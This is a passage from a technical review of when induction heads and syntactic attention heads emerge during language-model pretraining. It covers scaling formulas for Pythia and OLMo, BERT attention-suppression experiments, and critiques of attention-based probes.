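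With larger batches, induction heads formed after fewer updates but more tokens. Longer contexts had the same effect and also made the climb steeper. No induction heads formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. The best heads in those models scored fairly high only because a head with few tokens to choose from often attends to the right one by chance.

The team summarized the results in one equation, where U is the number of updates before the climb begins, B the batch size in sequences and C the context size in tokens:

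U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), with T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000.

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before induction heads form by about 23 percent, and doubling the context length cuts it by about 35 percent. Either change doubles the tokens per update, so the heads form after more tokens, about 55 percent more for the batch and 30 percent more for the context.

The fit used 35 models: 29 of the team's own and six Pythias from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The correlation between predicted and observed dates in tokens was 0.986. This overstates how well the formula works, because the team multiplied both the predicted and the observed number of updates by B × C to get tokens. That product varies by a factor of about 4,000 across the models, so even a mediocre prediction of the number of updates would give a high correlation. In cross-validation, which is a harder test, the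 team fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the other seven. The formula explained 77 to 93 percent of the variation, depending on which seven they held out.

Model size had no detectable effect on the number of updates needed. When the team added it to the equation, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. At the ends of that interval, a model ten times larger would need about a quarter fewer updates or a third more. The largest model tested was about 140 times the size of the smallest, and frontier models are far larger.

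The team also trained six combinations of batch and context size with three seeds each. The spread between seeds was small, about 2 to 16 percent. The averages also show where the formula misses:

| Batch × context | Updates, from the formula | Updates, observed | Tokens, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 × 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 × 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
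| 16 × 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 × 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 × 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The gains shrink at large batch sizes and context lengths. Going from 128 to 512 sequences per batch should have cut the number of updates by 40 percent but cut it by only 16 percent. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens of context should have cut it by 35 percent but cut it by only 11 percent. The team noticed the levelling-off above a batch size of 128 and related it to the critical batch size, beyond which more data per update barely improves the update.

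Very long contexts may even make induction heads form later. A longer context gives a head more tokens to search through, which slowed learning in earlier work on a synthetic recall task. The team saw hints of this delay in its own runs but considers the explanation unproven.

### Working the formula for Pythia

Pythia has B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, so

U = 574,000 / (1,024^0.37 × 2,048^0.62) ≈ 574,000 / (13.0 × 113) ≈ 390 updates.

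That is about 0.8 billion tokens. Every Pythia size has the same batch and context size, so the formula gives the same date for all of them.

The six Pythia models were among the 35 in the fit, so the 390 updates aren't a blind prediction. The team also fitted the equation to the six combinations in the table alone, which include no Pythia model. The average coefficients from those fits give about 330 updates, or 0.7 billion tokens. The formula's estimate is probably too early, because the last row of the table suggests that the number of updates may stop falling at around 800. In that case, Pythia's heads would start to form at about 1.7 billion tokens.

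The paper plots the Pythia models' observed dates against the predicted ones but doesn't list the values. The only official checkpoints near the predicted date are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so any first knot in that region depends on fitting lines through very few points.

The two papers by Aoyama and Wilcox give different batch sizes for Pythia. The 2025 paper gives 2,048, while the 2026 paper used 1,024 in its fit, which matches Pythia's documentation. With 2,048, the formula would have given about 300 updates and 1.3 billion tokens, so the mistake would have moved the date by more than half.

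The formula explains most of the gap between small GPT-2 models and Pythia. Aoyama and Wilcox report a threshold date of 64 million tokens for GPT-2 models trained with a batch size of 4 and a context length of 1,024. For those settings, the formula predicts 4,700 updates, or about 19 million tokens, which is 43 times earlier than its prediction for Pythia. The two threshold dates, 64 million and 2.1 billion tokens, differ by a factor of 33.

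The formula is less accurate for Olsson and colleagues' models. They used a context of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step, so a batch held about 128 sequences. The formula predicts a transition after roughly 360 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens, but their small models went through it at 1 to 3 billion. Their context was longer than any in the fit, and the gains from longer contexts had begun to flatten at 2,048 tokens. Their learning rate was also still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, so at step 360 it was about a quarter of its peak. Either the longer context or the lower learning rate could explain the delay, but no experiment has separated their effects.

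### How much repetition induction heads need

An induction head is useful only if the text repeats itself. To test how much repetition is enough, Schneider's team selected 64-token passages so that a chosen share contained at least one repeated pair of tokens. When the share was only 30 percent, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the heads stronger and made their strength rise more steeply during training. It had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began, although the rise tended to start earlier with more repetition in the few models tested.

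The team then separated two properties of a text:

- **Frequency** is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage.
- **Reliability** is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so frequency is 4/10. Of those four, A and E are followed by the same token as before, B is followed by E instead of C, and F ends the sequence, so reliability is 2/4.

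The team generated artificial text that had the word-pair statistics of CC100 but any frequency and reliability they chose, and trained 60 small models on it. Heads formed only above a boundary, which the team described as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

Whether induction heads form depends more on the reliability of repetition than on its frequency. When one token in ten is a repeat, reliability has to be about 0.37 for heads to form. When nine in ten are, 0.16 is enough. Heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the values swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs.

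This boundary doesn't carry over directly to real text. In CC100 passages of 64 tokens, average frequency is 0.17 and average reliability is 0.07, far below the boundary, but models trained on such passages still formed induction heads. This is probably because some passages repeat themselves a great deal and others hardly at all, so the averages understate what the model can learn from.

In a third experiment, the team built artificial languages. When frequency and reliability were high, heads formed in every language where each token influenced the next. Without that influence, prefix matching never developed, although other measures showed partial induction that the team couldn't explain. Near the boundary, at frequency 0.1 and reliability 0.3, heads formed in only one language. In that language, each token influenced the next, tokens in the same category behaved alike, and a few tokens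 were very common while most were rare, as in human language.

These results matter for dating induction heads because training corpora differ. In 1,024-token passages, measured with GPT-2's tokenizer, average reliability is 0.54 in the Pile, 0.30 in Dolma and 0.14 in CC100. If less repetition slows the climb without moving its start much, a model trained on a less repetitive corpus will pass any fixed threshold later.

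### Is OLMo's first checkpoint already too late?

Researchers disagree about whether OLMo's public checkpoints begin early enough to show the transition. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* excludes OLMo, reasoning that its first checkpoint, at step 1,000, probably comes after the transition. In Xu's results, the heads form well after that checkpoint.

Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. Xu planned to use ten checkpoints per model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but OLMoE has fewer because its public checkpoints start late. Xu ran each model on 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens, in which a pair A B appeared once and A came again at the end. For each head, Xu divided the attention from the final A to B by the average attention to other positions. A head counted as an induction head if this ratio, its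 selectivity, was at least 50. At a ratio of 50, B receives roughly 16 to 20 percent of the head's attention if the rest is spread evenly.

The three dates in the table are the first sampled checkpoints with at least three such heads. For OLMoE, 20 billion tokens is only an upper limit, because its first public checkpoint already had five or more. The finished OLMo model has only three heads above the threshold, so its date of 23 billion tokens marks when the last of them appeared, not when the transition began.

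Xu gives conflicting dates for OLMo's *first* induction head. The text puts it at about 10 billion tokens, but a table of when the final heads first appear puts one of them at 2 billion, the first checkpoint. The two also disagree on Pythia's first lasting head, which the table puts at 0.5 billion tokens and the text at about 6 billion. Pythia's published scores support the text, since its strongest head had a selectivity of 0.2 at 0.5 billion tokens and 3.9 at 1.1 billion. The table probably used a looser criterion, so 10 billion is the safer date for OLMo's first strong head.

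If so, OLMo lagged behind Pythia. The two models were trained on about the same number of tokens per update, and Pythia 1B had a strong induction head by step 1,000. The formula gives 330 to 390 updates for OLMo, depending on whether its context was 4,096 or 2,048 tokens, so the climb should have begun long before its first checkpoint.

Both sides could be right. OLMo's heads may have started to form before step 1,000 but still been weak then, strengthening slowly because its corpus repeats itself less than the Pile does. The measurements for Dolma fit this explanation, but Schneider's team has no figures for DCLM, the corpus Xu lists. Xu's comparison skips the public checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Prefix-matching scores at those checkpoints would show whether the heads strengthened slowly or appeared suddenly after step 1,000, but not when they began to form if that happened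 earlier.

Each of Xu's models also had only one training run, so some of the differences between them could be chance. The date of the first strong head doesn't identify which heads do the copying in the finished model, because the group's members change later in training.

### The date for Pythia

Xu's paper contains better evidence of when induction heads formed in Pythia 1B than its headline date of 6 billion tokens. The first strong ones formed between steps 512 and 1,000. No head had reached a selectivity of 50 at step 512, but by step 1,000 the best head had a selectivity of 125. The step 1,000 result comes from a separate check on a different set of checkpoints, in which Xu measured how high selectivity gets by chance by pointing the test at random positions instead of the correct one. At that step, 20 heads exceeded the level that 99 percent of the random measurements stayed below,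 which was about 1.5.

Aoyama and Wilcox's results for the 70M, 160M and 410M models point to the same interval. The prefix-matching scores first passed their threshold at step 1,000, and the in-context learning scores rose most between 1 and 2 billion tokens. The formula's start of 0.8 billion tokens is compatible with both, since it marks the start of the rise. In Pythia 1B, the selectivity of the strongest head rose from 0.2 at step 256 to 3.9 at step 512, so that head had probably begun to form by step 512.

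For Pythia models up to 1 billion parameters, the evidence best supports induction heads forming between steps 512 and 1,000, or 1.1 to 2.1 billion tokens. The same interval probably holds for the 2.8B and 6.9B models, since model size had no detectable effect on the date. This interval ends before the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens begins, so a detector that flags step 2,000 in an official Pythia model is at least one checkpoint late.

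## What happens when BERT acquires syntactic attention heads?

BERT-style models also change abruptly early in training. Some attention heads start to link words to their grammatical partners, the loss drops steeply, and the models soon get much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Chen and colleagues found that penalizing this kind of attention during training prevents much of the grammatical improvement. Their experiments are the main evidence that syntactic heads matter for learning, though something that develops along with the heads could account for some of the effect.

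### Reading a parse from attention

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it modifies, its parent, and labels the link with a grammatical relation. "The small bird builds ugly nests" has this parse:

| Word | Parent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | bird | Determiner |
| small | bird | Adjectival modifier |
| bird | builds | Subject |
| builds | none | Root of the sentence |
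| ugly | nests | Adjectival modifier |
| nests | builds | Direct object |

Attending to "builds" and "ugly" would help a model guess a hidden "nests". One head could specialize in finding the verb for a direct object, and another in linking adjectives to nouns. Chen and colleagues call this specialization syntactic attention structure.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, devised a simple test for it, a probe with nothing to train:

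1. Run BERT on a sentence and record how much attention each head pays from every token to every other.
2. Convert tokens to words. If a word consists of several tokens, add up the attention that goes to them and average the attention that comes from them.
3. For each word, take the other word that receives the most attention as the head's guess at the parent. Repeat the test in the opposite direction, where the parent attends to the word.
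4. Compare the guesses with the correct parses of *Wall Street Journal* sentences, one relation at a time.

One attention head in BERT found the verb for 86.8 percent of direct objects. The best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, found it for 40.0 percent. Another head found the noun for 94.3 percent of determiners, against 51.7 percent for the best such rule. For some relations, the heads did little better than the rule, as with noun compounds, where the best head scored 70.4 percent and the best rule 70.2 percent.

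No single head tracked syntax well overall. The best one found the correct syntactic parent for 34.5 percent of all words, compared with 26.3 percent from always guessing the next word. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019) reached the same conclusion for BERT and the related model RoBERTa in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*

The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) therefore combines the specialists. Chen and colleagues let each head guess the word with the most attention in either direction, pick the best head for each relation, and average their accuracies:

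UAS = Σ n(R) · a(R) / Σ n(R), summed over relations R,

where n(R) is the number of words with relation R and a(R) is the accuracy of the best head for it. Suppose a text has 300 determiners, 200 subjects and 100 direct objects, and the best heads get 94, 58 and 87 percent of them right. Then UAS is (282 + 116 + 87) / 600, or 81 percent.

UAS measures how far heads have specialized rather than how well BERT could parse a sentence by itself, because whoever computes the score has to know each word's relation to choose the head. Clark and colleagues came closer to testing how well BERT could parse. They trained a small classifier to find each word's parent from all the attention maps together, and it got 61 percent right, or 77 percent when it could also weight the heads according to the two words involved. The same classifier got only 30 percent right with attention maps from a BERT with random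 weights above the word vectors, so most of the grammatical information came from BERT's training.

### Two breaks in a row

Chen and colleagues trained BERT-base, which has 144 heads, with three random seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000 (about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens). UAS spiked at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues call the break in UAS the structure onset. As the loss kept falling, there was a second break in accuracy on BLiMP, which they call the capabilities onset.

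BLiMP contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". Because BERT doesn't assign a probability to a whole sentence, the team hid each token in turn and added up the log probabilities BERT gave to the correct tokens. BERT gets a pair right if the grammatical sentence has the higher total, so guessing gives 50 percent. On some of the 67 sets, accuracy fell at the structure onset before it rose.

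The team also checked whether the training steps had suddenly become larger, which could make gradual learning look abrupt. The learning rate had stopped rising at step 10,000, well before the transition. The breaks also remained when they plotted the curves against how far the parameters had moved instead of the number of steps.

Between the two onsets, the model's representations became more complex. The team measured this with intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a cloud of points spreads out. Their estimator divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds x for a share x^(−d) of the points, so the median ratio is about 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten.

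The intrinsic dimension fell for most of training. It dropped sharply just before the structure onset, rose until the capabilities onset, and then fell again. An estimate of Fisher information, based on the size of the loss gradient, rose and fell in the same way, while the size of the final layer's weights grew throughout training. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise in intrinsic dimension as a phase when the model quickly memorizes a lot of information before compressing it. This interpretation is more speculative than the two onsets, since the intrinsic dimension describes only one vector per text, the one at the marker that opens BERT's input.

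### Penalizing syntactic attention

The order of the two breaks suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic heads, but both could follow from some third change. Chen and colleagues tested the link by adding a term to the loss, called a regularizer, that rewards or penalizes syntactic attention while the model learns:

L = L_MLM + λ · Σ γ(i, j), summed over all pairs of linked words i and j.

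L_MLM is BERT's ordinary loss on hidden tokens, and γ is the strongest attention between the two words:

γ(i, j) = max α(i → j) + max α(j → i), with each maximum taken over all heads and layers.

In practice, the procedure works like this:

1. Before training, a parsing program marks the grammatical links in the Wikipedia part of the training text.
2. At each step, the training code finds the strongest attention in each direction for every linked pair and adds the two values to get γ.
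3. It adds up γ over all pairs, multiplies the sum by λ, and adds the result to the ordinary loss.
4. The usual update then lowers the total. If λ is positive, this pushes syntactic attention down, and if λ is negative, it pushes syntactic attention up.

Suppose one head puts 0.7 of its attention from "nests" on "builds" and another puts 0.2 of its attention from "builds" on "nests". Then γ is 0.9, and with λ = 0.001, the value the team used for suppression, this link adds 0.0009 to the loss. But for a long sequence with 400 links and an average γ of 1, the formula adds 0.4, which is large compared with an ordinary loss of about 2. Because γ uses the strongest head for each pair, moving the same attention pattern to a different head doesn't reduce the penalty.

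The team compared four conditions, with three seeds each. They trained each model further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, before testing it.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss at step 300,000 | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
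| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Suppression throughout training removed both onsets. The suppressed model's loss was higher than the ordinary model's, and its BLiMP accuracy was 7 points lower at step 100,000. By step 300,000, the accuracy gap had grown to 13 points, because the suppressed model's average accuracy had fallen even as its loss improved.

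Promoting syntactic attention produced syntactic heads earlier and sped up the early drop in loss, but the model ended up much worse at predicting words. Its loss of 2.39 corresponds to a typical probability of about 9 percent for the correct token, against 17 percent for the ordinary model. It was also no more accurate on grammar than the ordinary model at step 100,000. Grammatical ability thus seems to need some syntactic attention but not to benefit from more of it. In the promoted model, BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply before UAS had levelled off, and the team suggests that syntactic attention only has to reach some threshold.

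Brief suppression gave a slightly better model at step 100,000, but the team tried several durations and picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss at that step, the same measurement used to compare the models in the table. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the gain. By step 300,000, the two models had equal losses.

### The strategy that appears under suppression

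When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, the loss curve had a different break, at about step 6,000. The suppressed model briefly had a lower loss than the other models. Chen and colleagues concluded that it was learning another useful way to predict words, which they call the alternative strategy. In ordinary training, syntactic attention seems to crowd this strategy out. The team connects this with simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules first and sometimes to rely on them at the expense of better ones.

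They think the alternative strategy uses the general content of a long stretch of text rather than the grammar of nearby words. To test this, they took segments of different lengths, hid one token in each, and measured the probability the model gave to the correct token. In the suppressed model, predictions improved in jumps, first for the longest segments and then for shorter and shorter ones, starting at the break in the loss. The model's loss fell smoothly throughout these jumps. In the ordinary model, predictions for all lengths improved at the structure onset, but the team saved checkpoints less often by then and could have missed a similar sequence.

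The suppressed model's attention also depended much less on distance than that of an ordinary BERT, which attends most to the nearest words. The paper also measures the entropy of attention, or how widely a head spreads it, but reports that the suppressed model's entropy is higher than the ordinary model's in the text and lower in a figure caption. The evidence from segment length is therefore the better support.

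The timing of the release turned out to matter a great deal. The team trained models with the penalty on, switched it off at different steps, and measured them at step 100,000:

- **Released well before step 6,000:** the model went through the normal transition, with an earlier and larger spike in UAS.
- **Released around step 6,000:** the model was worse than with any other release time on every measure of quality. On BLiMP, this held for every category of grammar except ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words.
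- **Released long after step 6,000:** the spike in UAS never came, but the damage to the model's quality was more limited.

Comparing the models 50,000 steps after each was released gave the same pattern, so the worst models weren't simply those with the least time to recover.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a model is especially fragile in the middle of a transition. Before step 6,000, it is not yet committed to either strategy, so removing the penalty lets it acquire syntactic heads. Long afterwards, it relies on the alternative strategy and can keep improving it. In between, its parameters are reorganizing around the alternative strategy when the loss function that favours it suddenly changes, and the model may end up with neither strategy working well. This fits the results, but the experiments don't test it directly. They change only the syntactic penalty, and any other large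 change to the loss at that step might do the same damage. The learning rate was also still rising at step 6,000, which may have made training less stable.

It is also unclear how lasting the damage is. The paper describes an early critical learning period in its introduction, a window in which a model must learn something or lose the chance, but rejects the term in an appendix because models acquire syntactic attention as soon as the penalty is removed. Only models released from the penalty early do so. The comparison at step 300,000 includes the model released at step 3,000 but none released during the alternative transition.

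### Does suppression show that the heads matter?

Ablating a head in a fully trained model can be misleading about how the model learned, in two ways that intervening during training avoids. The trained model may depend on the head only because other components have adapted to its output, even if it could have learned the same ability without the head. Or the head may have been essential for learning something but have since become vestigial, like the human tailbone, as Chen and colleagues put it.

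Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four attention heads in the fully trained GPT-2 small that earlier work had identified as linking verbs to their subjects. They used sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which can continue with "blooming" if the model takes the flower as the subject or "made" if it takes the bed. They then forced all four heads to attend only to "bed" when processing the verb. On a scale where 1 means the model treats the flower as the subject and 0 means it treats the bed as the subject, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly got the subject right.

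They also redirected random sets of four other heads. In 12 percent of their simulations, this had a larger effect on the choice of continuation than redirecting the subject heads, which is too often to count as evidence that the subject heads are special. With a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, the random heads had the larger effect in only 3.5 percent. Timkey and Linzen call the evidence "mixed to negative" and suggest that the heads may have mattered more earlier in training. They couldn't check this in GPT-2 because its developers never released intermediate checkpoints, and they propose using Pythia instead. Stanford's retrained GPT-2 models would be a closer match to the original.

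Their study covers 48 sentences and one grammatical relation, in a different kind of model, so it doesn't contradict the BERT results. But it means that syntactic heads can be easy to find in a trained model that hardly depends on them. Chen and colleagues' conclusion about learning would still hold, provided that their regularizer affected little besides syntactic attention.

The suppression condition is the weakest point of the experiment. Grammatical partners are often next to each other. Clark and colleagues found, using fixed-distance rules, that the parent is the next word for about a quarter of all words, half of determiners and two-thirds of adjectives. Penalizing attention between partners therefore also penalizes attention to nearby words, and the suppressed model did attend less to its neighbours. Some of the damage could come from losing local context in general. Chen and colleagues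 didn't run the obvious control, which would penalize attention to words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated.

They accept that their penalty may affect something "strongly associated with" syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself, but argue that a narrowly targeted intervention makes this less likely. They also point out that when they shifted the structure onset to different times, the capabilities onset still came after it. This is good evidence against a coincidence of timing, since unrelated changes would have no reason to move together. But it doesn't separate syntactic attention from local attention, because the same penalty would shift both.

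The effect is also too small to fully support Chen and colleagues' claim that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical capabilities. Guessing gives 0.50 on BLiMP, so at step 100,000 the ordinary model was 24 points above chance and the suppressed model 17. By this measure, suppression removed about 30 percent of what the model had learned. At step 300,000 it removed about half, though the standard errors there are as large as 5 points. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the same abilities. That is plausible, but it would make syntactic attention the usual way BERT handles much of its grammar, not the only way.

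Aoyama and Wilcox ran the closest repetition of the experiment, adapting the probe to GPT-style models. In Pythia, UAS jumped after about 512 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose sharply right after. In two-layer GPT-2 models, part of the grammatical improvement came before the syntactic heads. BLiMP accuracy started to rise after 4 million tokens, paused between 32 and 64 million while UAS jumped, and then rose again.

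Aoyama and Wilcox then trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a version of the same penalty. At λ = 0.001, UAS rose briefly and then declined to almost zero. At λ = 0.01, it barely rose at all. From the point where the transition would normally have occurred, BLiMP accuracy was highest in the ordinary model and lowest in the most strongly penalized one. This extends the causal result to a second type of model, but the penalty has the same problem with nearby words. They also warn that other behaviours that normally follow the transition, such as memorization, may still occur when the transition is suppressed.

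Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern without intervening, in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters and followed five kinds of grammatical contrast from BLiMP. Accuracy passed 80 percent first on sentence pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text, and later on the rest. Over the same period, attention from the agreeing word to the word that determines its form became concentrated in a few heads. This fits the idea that specialized heads support general grammatical rules, but it's a correlation, like the original order of the two onsets.

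### Do attention weights show what a model uses?

Everything so far depends on treating attention weights as meaningful, and researchers have long disagreed about whether that is legitimate. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often didn't match other measures of which words mattered to a prediction, and that very different attention patterns could give the same prediction. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes a similar result by Serrano and Smith, who set the highest attention weight to zero and often saw no change in the model's answer.

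Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by the word. In a simpler diagnostic model, the alternative attention patterns did poorly but the learned patterns helped, so the learned patterns do contain useful information about the text. Both sides worked mainly with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still describes the debate as unresolved, with no definitive theoretical support for either side.

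BERT itself has heads whose large attention weights have almost no effect. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to the marker that separates segments of text. Clark and colleagues found that, from layer 5 onward, slightly changing this attention would barely change the loss. They suggest that a head attends to the marker when its function doesn't apply. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for instance, words other than nouns mostly attend to the marker. A head's attention to a grammatical partner might matter just as little, and UAS doesn't measure whether it does.

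Clark and colleagues argue in their defence that a head that tracks a grammatical relation shows something about what a model has learned, even if the model doesn't always use it. Chen and colleagues can't rely on this argument because they claim that the model needs such heads. They concede that attention weights don't reliably show how information flows. But they changed attention during training and measured the effect on the model's behaviour, so their evidence of damage to grammar doesn't depend on what the weights mean.

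However, the experiment shows that the penalty has an effect, but not how. In later layers, a word's vector already contains information from other words, so a model under the penalty could still get some facts about a word's parent by attending to a third word. This may be one reason BLiMP accuracy fell without collapsing.

### Why the heads appear suddenly

In ordinary pretraining, each step brings new text, so models that train longer also see more data. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) separated training time from dataset size by training small BERT models, with four layers of eight heads, on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. For each of five seeds, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on unseen text. Syntactic heads appeared sharply within a certain range of dataset sizes. Models with too little data overfitted early and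 never developed them, however long they trained. The four most common grammatical relations emerged at about the same dataset size. The paper's overall UAS uses one head for all relations, so its values aren't comparable with Chen and colleagues'.

The paper also analyses a simplified attention model. Let C be the curvature of the loss at the start of training, which measures how strongly the loss pushes a head toward a useful feature. The head's alignment with the feature grows as e^(Cτ) over training time τ, so the feature takes a time proportional to 1/C to appear. For a fixed dataset, let α be the number of examples divided by the length of the token vectors, and let λ now be the strength of a penalty on large weights. The head does not learn the feature unless α exceeds λ/C, so for a given λ, the amount of data it needs is also proportional to 1/C.

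The match is exact only under strong simplifications, including a very large penalty. Still, it suggests that part of the abruptness in BERT could reflect how much text a model needs before a grammatical pattern stands out from noise, and not only how training proceeds.

Experiments on artificial tasks suggest that the search for the right attention pattern can also delay learning. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found that pushing attention toward or away from the correct pattern changes how long a small transformer stays stuck before its loss drops. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar effect on other tasks. In one, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but learned the task in under 1,000 when the training code raised its attention to the correct positions. With this change,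 the loss also no longer dropped suddenly.

Promoting syntactic attention in BERT had a similar benefit early in training but then left the model with a much higher loss. The artificial tasks have one correct attention pattern, so more of it can only help. A model of real text needs heads for topic, position and repetition as well as syntax, and rewarding only grammatical links draws attention away from these.

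## How firm is the date of the syntactic transition?

The date of the syntactic transition depends on the training run, the rule used to pick the date, and whether one counts steps or tokens. In all three of Chen and colleagues' runs, the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and the syntactic heads appeared at the start of that fall. The public MultiBERTs models, trained with almost the same recipe, already had their syntactic heads at step 20,000. GPT-style models acquire them at other times.

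### How the window and the checkpoints move the date

Chen and colleagues' formula finds the step t where the gain over the next Δ steps exceeds the gain over the previous Δ steps by the most. The choice of Δ matters, as an invented series of UAS values shows. The lower rows give the formula's result at each step:

| Step | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 |
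|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAS (percent) | 20 | 21 | 22 | 24 | 30 | 50 | 52 | 53 | 53 |
| Δ = 5,000 | | 0 | 1 | 4 | **14** | −18 | −1 | −1 | |
| Δ = 10,000 | | | 6 | **23** | 14 | −23 | −21 | | |

With a window of 5,000 steps, the break is at step 20,000. With a window of 10,000, it moves to step 15,000, because the wider window includes the jump between steps 20,000 and 25,000. If checkpoints had been saved only every 10,000 steps, there would be no checkpoint at step 15,000, and the wider window would also put the break at step 20,000.

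When no checkpoint exists at distance Δ, Chen and colleagues estimate the missing value from the available ones, but this doesn't make the date more precise. If they interpolate linearly, the curve bends only at checkpoints, so for any Δ up to the checkpoint spacing, the break falls on a checkpoint. With checkpoints only at steps 0, 20,000 and 40,000, the formula would return step 20,000 for any curve that bends upward there, regardless of when the real change happened.

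For the loss, the formula needs the opposite sign. A falling curve bends upward where it levels off, so the formula as written would find the end of a drop instead of its start.

Chen and colleagues measure the UAS spike as the gain over the 5,000 steps after the structure onset. If they used the same window to date the onset, the date is uncertain by a few thousand steps, a large margin given that the whole drop in loss takes about 10,000 steps.

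### What the three runs have in common

The timing of the UAS spike and the order of the two breaks were consistent across the three runs. The runs differed more afterwards, when UAS was less stable with some seeds than with others.

BLiMP accuracy is pass-or-fail, so it can jump when a model has barely changed. If a model's relative preference for the grammatical sentence rises from 0.48 to 0.52 on many BLiMP pairs, accuracy on those pairs goes from 0 to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues still found the breaks when they used two continuous measures instead. In place of BLiMP accuracy, they used the relative preference itself, p / (p + p̄), where p is the probability of the grammatical option and p̄ is the probability of the ungrammatical one. In place of UAS, they used the amount of attention on the correct word.

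The same held for the three measures used in place of the step number: the overall size of the weights, their distance from the starting point, and the length of the path they took from there. The path length is approximate because it is the sum of straight-line distances between saved checkpoints, which leaves out any detours.

These checks show that the break isn't an artifact of the scoring or the unit of time. The three runs used different seeds but the same code, data and settings, so their agreement shows that the date is reproducible for that recipe but is little evidence about other recipes.

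### What MultiBERTs can and cannot confirm

Chen and colleagues repeated their measurements on the five MultiBERTs runs with intermediate checkpoints. UAS had already plateaued by step 20,000, the first checkpoint after the start. BLiMP accuracy seemed to have risen by then too, and the loss fell much more slowly afterwards. The checkpoints are too far apart to show when UAS spiked or whether BLiMP accuracy had a clear break.

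The untrained model has no syntactic heads, so they could have formed at any point between step 0 and step 20,000, a span of up to 2.6 billion tokens. The whole induction transition in Pythia would fit within that interval. MultiBERTs confirms that syntactic heads form early, but the official checkpoints provide only the two endpoints of the interval, which isn't enough to distinguish a sudden spike from a steady climb.

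The interval does show that the MultiBERTs models were faster. Chen and colleagues' models were only beginning their transition at about step 20,000, when the MultiBERTs models had finished theirs. The MultiBERTs models also reached a slightly lower loss and slightly higher BLiMP accuracy. It's not clear why the two sets of models differed. Both teams used the same batch size, sequence length and peak learning rate, and the same 10,000 steps of warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs to that peak. They used different versions of Wikipedia and different software, and Chen and colleagues planned runs of one million steps, while the MultiBERTs team planned runs of two million. The longer schedule lowers the learning rate more slowly, but at step 20,000 the two learning rates differ by only about 1 percent.

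Retraining the models narrows the interval. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) started from the same five initial models and saved 29 additional checkpoints up to step 20,000. At each checkpoint, they trained linear classifiers (probes) to predict linguistic properties, including each word's grammatical relation, from the model's vectors. Probe scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The scores also matched those from the official checkpoints well where the two sets overlapped, between steps 20,000 and 40,000.

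The transition in MultiBERTs probably falls in this stretch, but a probe detects information in a word's vector however it got there, while UAS measures whether particular heads attend to the right words. The scores for grammatical relations also kept climbing slowly until about step 100,000, long after UAS had levelled off in the official models. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues released their checkpoints, so anyone could measure UAS on them and see directly when the heads developed.

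If the heads do form between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the change happens during the learning-rate warm-up, which was not the case in Chen and colleagues' own runs. The rising learning rate could then have affected when the change happened and how steep it was.

### Steps, tokens and a misprint

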